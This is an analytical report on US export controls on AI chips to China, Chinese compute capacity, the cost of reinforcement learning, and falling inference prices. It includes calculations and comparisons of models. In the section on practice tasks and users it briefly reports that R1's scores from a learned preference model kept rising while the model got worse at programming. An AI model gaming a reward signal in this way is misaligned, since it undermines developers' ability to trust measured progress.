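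Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer that could not import H100s could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the capacity that China rents abroad at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026. The same forecast, made before the November rule, projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

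### The rules in force in December 2026

The November rule stops short of calling rental an export. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total rating of 12 million, summed over any data centers that work together as one. In H100s, that is

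12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

Data centers that already exceed the limit must get a licence by February 17, 2027, or risk losing future shipments. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

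Older controls still apply, including one that BIS restated in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Since November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever the subsidiary is located.

The export controls still have at least one gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

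The rule may last longer than some of its predecessors. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which suggests support beyond the Commerce Department. Businesses also reacted quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for data centers with Chinese tenants. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule.

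### What China can build for itself

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the center's capacity. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and blurred fan blades and water vapor suggested that three of them were running.

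Epoch AI used its estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips the Horinger site probably contains. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, with a combined computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

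The world's largest data center had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, so Horinger is about two years behind the record. The record has doubled every seven months since then, while Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s in early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at that rate and the projection is right, Horinger's capacity will have fallen to about 3 percent of the record by early 2028.

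One site is weak evidence of a country's total computing capacity, so the table gives broader estimates in H100-equivalents. The smuggling figure is the rough conversion from gigawatts above.

| What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's chip output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Capacity China rents abroad, 2026 | about 1 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China, all years | about 1 million |
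| OpenAI's own capacity | about 1.7 million |
| Nvidia's chip output in 2026 | 23 million |

OpenAI has about twice the computing power that Huawei will add this year for all its customers, based on the OpenAI figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Rented and smuggled chips each gave Chinese companies about as much computing power as a year of Huawei's output, so losing either could matter more than anything Huawei does in 2027.

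*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) attributes Huawei's lower output of computing power to its making fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. According to Epoch AI, about 510,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use foreign memory from Huawei's stockpile or from smugglers. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

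Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's at serving users. To write an answer, a chip must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. If the better version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. DeepSeek said in December that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Using Huawei's chips to serve users frees Nvidia chips for training, which helps DeepSeek even if it never trains a large model on the 950.

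Training AI models is harder on Chinese chips than on Western ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

### How a shortage of chips slows a developer

The time a training run takes is

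time = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*)

where *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *s* the top speed of each, and *u* the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. The table assumes they achieve 40 percent of that. It uses Epoch AI's estimates for two models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and xAI's closed Grok 4. The Grok estimate is speculative.

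| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 750, the limit in the November rule | 224 days | 53 years |
| 81,000, Horinger | 2 days | 6 months |
| 1.1 million, Colossus 2 | 4 hours | 13 days |

The final training run for a model like Kimi K2.5 therefore needs little computing capacity compared with what China already has. Even a cluster at the legal limit could finish the run in about seven months, though few developers would want to wait that long.

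Most of a developer's compute goes to experiments. A team with a tenth of the chips can test a tenth as many ideas at a given model size, or it can test them on smaller models and risk that the results won't hold for larger ones. Either option delays the next model in a way that wouldn't show up in an estimate of training compute. Reinforcement learning also uses a growing share of chips.

Users compete for the same machines. A closed developer that runs short of chips can raise prices, limit use or delay a launch. An open-weight developer can also let other companies host its model, so it may need fewer chips of its own.

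Export controls can take years to affect Chinese AI developers. Companies keep the chips they already own, and they usually buy more when they expect a ban. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's chips took about four months to go from sale to operation, and training a model on them takes perhaps three more. The biggest delay comes from growth in the compute needed to train a competitive model. A fixed number of chips is plenty while a good model requires 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but far too few once it requires a hundred times more.

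### Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4

In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the ECI and Grok 4 scores 147.4. Moonshot released its model in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4, and used about one eighty-sixth of the estimated training compute:

(5.0 × 10²⁶) / (5.8 × 10²⁴) ≈ 86

The two scores are effectively tied because their uncertainty ranges almost coincide. Epoch AI marks its figure for Grok 4 "Speculative" because xAI has not published the amount. Even if the true figure were a third as large, the ratio would still be 29.

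General progress in algorithms can't explain a ratio as large as 86. Pilz and colleagues cite a rate for image recognition at which the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. At that rate, progress over the interval between the two models would account for a factor of about 1.7. Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve more than 3,000-fold a year to explain the whole ratio.

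The choice of Grok 4 explains more. Other models in the same data give smaller ratios.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated (open-weight) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
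| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher, although its estimated compute was less than a seventh of Grok 4's. Either xAI used its chips unusually inefficiently or at least one of the estimates is wrong. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-5.

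One rough way to divide up the original ratio is

86 ≈ 7.6 × 1.5 × 3 × 2.5

The factor of 7.6 is the difference between Grok 4 and GPT-5, and the factor of 1.5 is algorithmic progress between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. The factor of 3 is a guess at the saving from distillation, in line with Epoch AI's "factor of several". The remaining factor of 2.5 could come from Moonshot's own engineering or from training aimed at public tests. It also reflects Kimi K2.5's score, which was nearly two points below GPT-5's.

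Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the updated DeepSeek-R1 make a better comparison, because Epoch AI is more confident in both estimates. R1 matched Claude's score three months later with about an eighth of the compute, which is still a large reduction but much more plausible than a factor of 86.

The training compute of the leading Chinese open-weight models also barely grew. In Epoch AI's data, R1, V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and several others from May 2025 to January 2026 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while the best score among them rose by six points. A chip shortage would produce that pattern, because developers who can't use more compute have to get more out of what they have. But developers might also have chosen to keep their models cheap to run. OpenAI, which was not short of chips in the same way, used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

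### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Six months later, DeepSeek published R1. Liang may well have been right about the chips, but his complaint would have been a poor basis for predicting how far Chinese models would lag behind US ones.

In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training compute, and that the company planned to use more. Gaps in knowledge are a plausible weakness for a developer short of chips, because a model can learn to reason from a fairly small number of good examples but needs an enormous amount of text to learn facts.

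Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took most of his team's computing power. He said OpenAI, by contrast, could devote a massive amount of computing power to research on its next generation of models. Alibaba is one of the largest cloud companies in China, so smaller developers are probably in a worse position.

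A Moonshot source quoted by Reuters in November predicted that the gap between major models would double to a year or more if the company lost its rented chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript of more recent remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's computing resources.

Some Chinese companies play down the shortage. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If those accelerators were as fast as the Ascend 910C, they had enough raw speed to do this, since they could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in under a week at the same 40 percent efficiency. It is much less certain that they would run reliably enough to reach that efficiency.

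All these speakers have interests that could bias what they say about chips. A developer that is behind may blame its chips, and one that is raising money may claim not to need better ones. A company with smuggled chips has reason not to disclose how many it has. Lin's account and the V3.2 report are more useful because they describe specific effects of a shortage rather than its general severity.

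### Efficiency against a growing need

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers have made up for the missing chips with better methods. Evidence from training compute partly supports this. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, not to copying, and describes Moonshot's work on agent swarms as homegrown. The chip shortage may even have encouraged such work.

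However, better methods also help the leading developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of what they learn, and American developers can apply it to ten times as many chips.

The controls only partly deprived China of chips, which is another weakness in the argument. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally, and other Chinese developers rented chips they could not buy. If the estimates of smuggling and rental are roughly right, smuggled and rented chips gave China more computing power than the chips Huawei made in 2026. Chinese developers' progress over four years of partial controls is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well they would do under tight controls.

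The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which supports the controls, argues that the shortage will worsen because China's demand for computing power is growing exponentially. It estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch AI's figures, three million H200s equal more than three years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, which fits that estimate.

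By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei would need to make about 13 times as much as it does now to reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The Council's claim that even a hundredfold increase would not be enough is hard to reconcile with these figures. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, but not nearly enough to raise the required increase from 13 times to more than 100.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Chinese developers lost smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models in the same month, and illustrates the result with a US lead that grows from between three and six months to nine. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the losses halved a Chinese developer's computing power, and the cost of a given level of performance kept falling by 3.6 times a year. The developer would eventually reach each level later by

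log 2 / log 3.6 ≈ 0.54 years

or about six and a half months. That would be a large increase, but it assumes that the new rule works and that developers find no other source of chips.

The supporters' view seems more likely to be right about the next two years than about the last four. Chinese developers have so far needed little compute for the models they trained, and had more of it than the controls were meant to allow, but both conditions are now changing. The prediction that the controls will constrain them later is hard to refute, though, because supporters can respond to a short lag by saying the controls need more time. The prediction would be more convincing if supporters said when they expect the lag to grow.

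### Rules and capacity as signals

New export rules are easy to observe and come well before any effect on the lag, but their record as a signal is poor. In the year after October 2023, when BIS closed the H800 loophole, the gap between the best Chinese and American models on the ECI shrank. The H20 ban of April 2025 is harder to judge. The gap grew during 2025, but the government lifted the ban within about three months, and models released that year mostly ran on chips that developers already had. The AI Diffusion Rule and the rule on half-owned companies would have been false alarms because BIS abandoned the first and suspended the second before either could have much effect.

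The 2022 and 2023 rules were also unlikely to lengthen the open-weight lag at first, because Meta published some of the best open-weight models until late 2024 and could buy all the chips it wanted. Chip controls on China can affect the lag only while Chinese companies lead in open weights.

Because the policy has changed so often, it makes sense to ignore the announcement of a rule and watch whether it is still in force six months later and whether chips have stopped moving. Cancelled cloud contracts, halted server shipments and the price of renting an H100 in Malaysia would provide evidence sooner than the next model release. By those standards, the November 2026 rule has started more strongly than its predecessors. It can't have affected the lag yet, because data centers have until February 17 to comply. If developers then need three months to train a model, the first affected releases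 would come in May 2027 or later.

Installed capacity is harder to measure, and the high estimate for Horinger is four times the low one. Satellite images can't show who is using the chips, and they would miss a few thousand smuggled chips in an ordinary building. But Washington can't reverse capacity as quickly as it can reverse a rule, and changes in capacity can be seen further ahead. A building at Horinger takes about two years to go from an empty shell to full operation, so most of the capacity the site will have in early 2028 is already visible.

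The gap in computing capacity has not so far predicted how far Chinese models lag behind US ones. China has had far less computing power than the US throughout the period in which its models caught up, so the gap alone would have wrongly suggested a slowdown every year. A better measure is how long the largest Chinese sites would need to train a model the size of the current frontier models. Horinger would need about six months to train Grok 4, according to the speculative estimate. If the leading models of 2028 take ten times as much compute, the expanded Horinger site would need almost three years. Chinese developers could shorten that by linking several sites or by finding methods that need less compute, as they have before, but they would have to improve much faster than the leaders to stay as close as they are now.

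## DeepSeek-R1 and after: the rising cost of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made catching up look cheap in January 2025, when it released the reasoning model R1. It built R1 from V3, a strong base model it already had, using reinforcement learning (RL) that would have cost about $294,000 at rental prices. Closed developers have since spent far more on RL. If RL becomes the main cost of a leading model, followers will no longer be able to add the newest abilities to an existing model cheaply, and they should take longer to catch up.

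### How the training uses compute

*Pretraining* teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and RL comes afterwards. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the loop behind R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason by RL alone:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. An attempt can run to 32,768 tokens, and late in training to 65,536.
2. A program scores each attempt, by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or by running code against test cases.
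3. The program compares each score with the other scores for the same question.
4. A training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The updated model starts on new questions.

The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that the model solves only some of the time, and has to keep finding harder ones as the model improves.

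DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 rounds of reinforcement learning, a total of 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per active parameter and training on it takes six. Generation can still take longer, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every new token. Scoring takes almost no compute when a program only has to compare two numbers. It takes more when the model is learning to act as an agent, because each attempt needs a computer to work on. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

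Reinforcement learning also requires building practice tasks. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 *environments* (simulated settings in which a model uses tools to reach a goal) and 85,000 prompts, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

### What developers have published

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 2,664,000 H800 GPU hours, and post-training took only about 5,000, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1 and R1-Zero together took another 147,000 GPU hours, excluding the training of the base model and trial runs on a smaller model.

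V3.2's report says only that post-training cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining. If that refers to V3's pretraining, post-training took at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or about $530,000 at the same rental price.

xAI's figure for Grok 4 comes from a chart in its launch video, in which RL compute looks about as large as pretraining compute. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, describes the chart and doubts that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached that point by October 2025.

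| Model | Date | Weights | RL or post-training, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | Open | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Open | 5.5% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | about 100%, read from a chart |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | over 10% |

Moonshot's 2026 models are harder to place in this series. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced joint RL on text and images and a way to split a job among many agents working in parallel. For Kimi K3, the number of sandboxes is known, but converting it into a share of compute would require knowing how long the attempts lasted.

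OpenAI has disclosed even less than xAI. It published a chart indicating that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. The presenters didn't say which kind of training the chart covered, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was almost certainly RL alone. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 charts.

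Outside estimates are a poor substitute for developers' own figures. Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL used about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million, or 20 percent of the cost of pretraining. By DeepSeek's own figures, it cost less than a third of that. R1-Zero also can't have generated more than about 0.2 trillion tokens, even if every attempt reached the length limit. Estimates are probably worse for closed developers, since DeepSeek is the most open of the leading ones.

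### When catching up stops being cheap

Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. Early increases added little to the total cost because pretraining cost so much more. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units. The last column shows how much longer a follower with a fixed budget would have to wait to afford each step if the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, as in the earlier estimates.

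| RL | Total | Rise in total cost | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times | under 1 month |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times | 16 months |

The waits assume that followers' budgets stay fixed, but those budgets do grow. Nobody knows whether RL gets cheaper at the assumed rate either, so the waits are not forecasts. The jump in the last row doesn't depend on either assumption. It occurs because the cost of RL rises tenfold with each row, but the total cost more than doubles only in the last.

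The leading AI developers also face the rising cost of reinforcement learning (RL). Epoch AI expected RL compute to grow tenfold every three to five months until it reached the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps in 2026, and then to grow about fourfold a year, in line with training compute as a whole.

A slower leader sounds like good news for followers, but it can lengthen the lag. While RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's RL compute was using as much as the leader had used four months before. At fourfold a year, the same follower is using what the leader used

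log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years

before. Better methods would shorten that, but the follower would have fallen further behind in time without falling any further behind in compute.

### How returns level off

How much this matters depends on what the extra RL buys. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on the question, mostly with a small model of 8 billion parameters. They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems that the model solved as training went on, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

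*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share solved before RL, *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches, and *C* is the compute spent so far. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. *B* was about 2 for the best recipe.

| Compute, relative to *C*mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One third | 10% |
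| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 90% |
| 10 times | 99% |

If the leader uses ten times *C*mid, a follower who uses three times *C*mid gets nine tenths of the gain with less than a third of the compute. On a single curve like this one, the rising cost of RL would mostly hurt the leader.

But the leader can move to a higher curve, because letting the model write longer attempts raised the ceiling, as did using a larger model. A version of Llama 4 with 16 expert networks beat the small model's final result with a sixth of its RL compute. Moonshot seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot argues that open developers kept improving their RL while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters, and that they would hit a ceiling if they continued. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Getting past the ceiling therefore means returning to pretraining,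 which is also expensive.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, suggest why the base model matters. They compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after RL on mathematics, with 16 answers per question. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, down from 3.24, and only 12.7 percent of its answers took an approach that the base model had not tried on that question. Much of the training therefore made the model better at choosing among approaches it could already use. Sixteen samples can miss approaches that the base model rarely uses, so the true share of new ones is probably lower.

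They also show that both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale can approximate the gains over part of a training run. A developer that sees only part of a run may therefore not know whether performance is close to a ceiling. How well the fitted curves predicted later performance depended on the training data and on the subject of the test. Khatri and colleagues' curve is good evidence about mathematics but weak evidence about how much RL can improve a software agent.

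Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. OpenAI's charts for AIME suggest that raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes either 10,000 times as much RL or letting the model think 100 times as long. One reason is that each attempt provides so little information for training. A model may write thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether its answer was right. Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

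The closed frontier has not slowed down since. It gained 12 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index in the eight months from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, a rate of 18 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since o1. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the recent gain came from RL, so the gain doesn't refute Ord's estimate of the returns to RL, which rests on one company's results in one contest. But the prediction that expensive RL would hold the leaders back while followers caught up has been wrong so far.

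### Practice tasks and users

A follower has to match the leader's supply of reinforcement learning problems as well as its chips. Epoch AI notes that suitable problems are limited and that it may be hard to write or generate enough varied ones. Competition mathematics has thousands of old problems with known answers, but nobody has a similar archive of week-long office projects with a reliable way to mark them.

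Training on one kind of task doesn't reliably improve a model's skill at others, which makes the shortage worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems, the models' scores on many other subjects moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved coding but not every other subject. A developer that wants one model to do accounting, programming and lab work well probably has to build practice tasks for each.

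A closed developer can keep its training environments private, and copying the finished model's answers doesn't reveal them. Moonshot has published the software that runs its sandboxes, which saves other developers much engineering work, but they still have to supply the tasks.

Users are a second source of training tasks. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug supplies a realistic task and, by keeping or rejecting the result, a rough score. In his mid-2026 forecasts in Interconnects, Lambert suggests that closed developers might run RL directly on this feedback through tools such as Claude Code and Codex. He expects closed developers to benefit most in work that keeps changing, such as helping an individual professional, and expects open models to do well in repetitive automation.

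An open-weight developer gets less of this feedback for each person who uses its model. When a company runs Kimi on its own machines, Moonshot sees neither the task nor the result. Moonshot and Z.ai do have their own subscribers, so the disadvantage is only partial. User feedback is also an unreliable way to score a model's work, because people accept work with hidden mistakes. R1's developers had a similar problem when they used a model of human preferences for scoring. With too much of this training, the scores kept rising while R1 got worse at programming contests, so they limited it to the last 400 steps.

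Neither advantage has shown up clearly in the lag so far.

### Cheaper ways to get the same skill

A developer behind the frontier can skip much of the reinforcement learning (RL) by training on a stronger model's reasoning. DeepSeek gave six small models some of R1's abilities by fine-tuning them on 800,000 examples, without RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from examples generated by OpenAI's o3-mini, and its RL then used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as its pretraining, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra trained first on examples generated by R1 and scored about as well as R1, after RL that used less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining its base model.

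These cases show that a model can score well without a large RL budget. They are weaker evidence about the frontier, because each student model learned from a model that somebody else had already paid to train, and the leading open-weight developers have few such models left to learn from.

Better methods also cut the bill. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in one test from 52 to 61 percent by doing the arithmetic in the model's final layer more precisely, a fix that the Chinese developer MiniMax had published. Moonshot says that changes to Kimi K3's design, data and training recipe made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Against a 5.5-fold rise in total cost, a gain of that size would still leave a follower paying

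5.5 / 2.5 = 2.2 times

as much as before.

Finding good methods also takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues' study used 2.7 times as many chip-hours as R1 and R1-Zero, on much faster chips. They also found that methods that look best in short runs can do worse than others in long ones, so a developer with only enough compute for short runs may pick the wrong method. Fitting a curve to the first half of a run reduces this risk, because the curve predicted the second half well. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely matched the result at 100,000.

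Open weights also spread the cost, because a published model contains the RL its developer has already done and the next developer can start from there. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) describe how their company, Applied Compute, sells further RL on Kimi K3 and has trained a coding agent this way. They had to rebuild parts of their system because a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters strained it so much. Few customers will be able to run this training on their own machines, but they can improve on Moonshot's work without repeating it.

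### What happened to the lag

The ECI covers the whole period in which RL grew. For each open-weight model, the table gives the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the release of its weights. Each of the eight models set a new high score for open-weight models when it came out.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 months |
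| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 5.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 4.6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.7 months |

The first row makes R1 look closer to the frontier than it was. R1 scored above o1-preview, released in September 2024, but below the full o1, released that December. On Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind. Even starting from 130 days, the lag grew during 2025, when closed developers were raising their RL budgets fastest.

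DeepSeek's V3.2 report said in December 2025 that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening, and attributed this partly to open developers' low spending on post-training. DeepSeek was well placed to judge and its explanation was plausible, but it was also introducing a model that it presented as the remedy. The claim describes 2025 fairly well, but it was wrong as a prediction for the next twelve months, because open models' lag was shorter by the following summer.

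Open developers' own spending on RL may explain the recovery. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more RL, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's measure. But K3 was also far larger than earlier open-weight models, and both models may have gained from distillation, so RL is not the whole explanation.

There is a strong reason to expect the rising cost of RL to slow diffusion, and it would give early warning because developers use the compute before they release the model. But outsiders can hardly observe it. Closed developers publish ratios and unlabeled charts, and open ones publish their figures with the finished model, when the lag is already measurable. The most useful number in the next reports from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai will be the cost of post-training as a share of the cost of pretraining. At 10 percent, a follower can still increase its RL tenfold while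 less than doubling its total cost. At 100 percent, the same increase would multiply the total cost by five and a half, and the follower would be much more likely to drop out.

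## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

Frontier models cost more to train each year, but the price of using a given level of capability keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Much of the fall comes from better chips and methods, which also help other developers catch up, so a slower fall might be an early sign that diffusion will slow. But the price is an uncertain signal, because a closed model can get cheaper without anyone else learning to build it.

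### Pricing a test score

An analyst who wants the price of a fixed capability looks for the cheapest way to reach a set score at each date:

1. Choose a test and a score, such as 75 percent on GPQA Diamond.
2. List every model on sale that reaches the score, at each of its reasoning settings.
3. Work out what each one costs per question.
4. Record the lowest cost, and repeat for later dates.

The cost in step 3 is

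cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The number of tokens matters as much as their price. Suppose one model costs $10 per million output tokens and uses 2,000 of them per question, while another costs $2 per million and uses 20,000. The output for each question costs 2 cents with the first model and 4 cents with the second, even though the second model's tokens cost a fifth as much.

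Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, applied this method to five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The lowest price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, which over a year comes to

1 / (1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 13 times

The rate was 7 to 10 times a year on games and 16 to 19 times on mathematics.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give a more dramatic example. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released a model that could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. (They call it o3, but the model that came out that day was o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. From those rounded prices, the fall is

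$0.30 / $0.0004 = 750 times

or more than 80 times a year. Epoch AI's own figure is 725. At the average rate of 13 times a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

Prices fall fastest when a score is new, which explains part of the difference. Roodman and Bye find that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly in between, a new score should get about 140 times cheaper in its first 18 months.

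A single price cut may explain the rest. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens in the summer of 2026. The example probably uses the new price, because at the old one 0.04 cents would have bought 400 input tokens and no output. Without the cut, the fall would have been about 150-fold, which is close to normal for a new score.

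The price of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the score ages, so a chart that follows one score for years will show a slowdown even if nothing in the industry has changed. Comparing scores of the same age is safer, for example the first-year price drop for a score that models first reached in 2025 and for one they first reached in 2026.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other studies estimate that prices fall by anywhere from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found much slower declines using the price of running a whole test, which takes longer answers into account.

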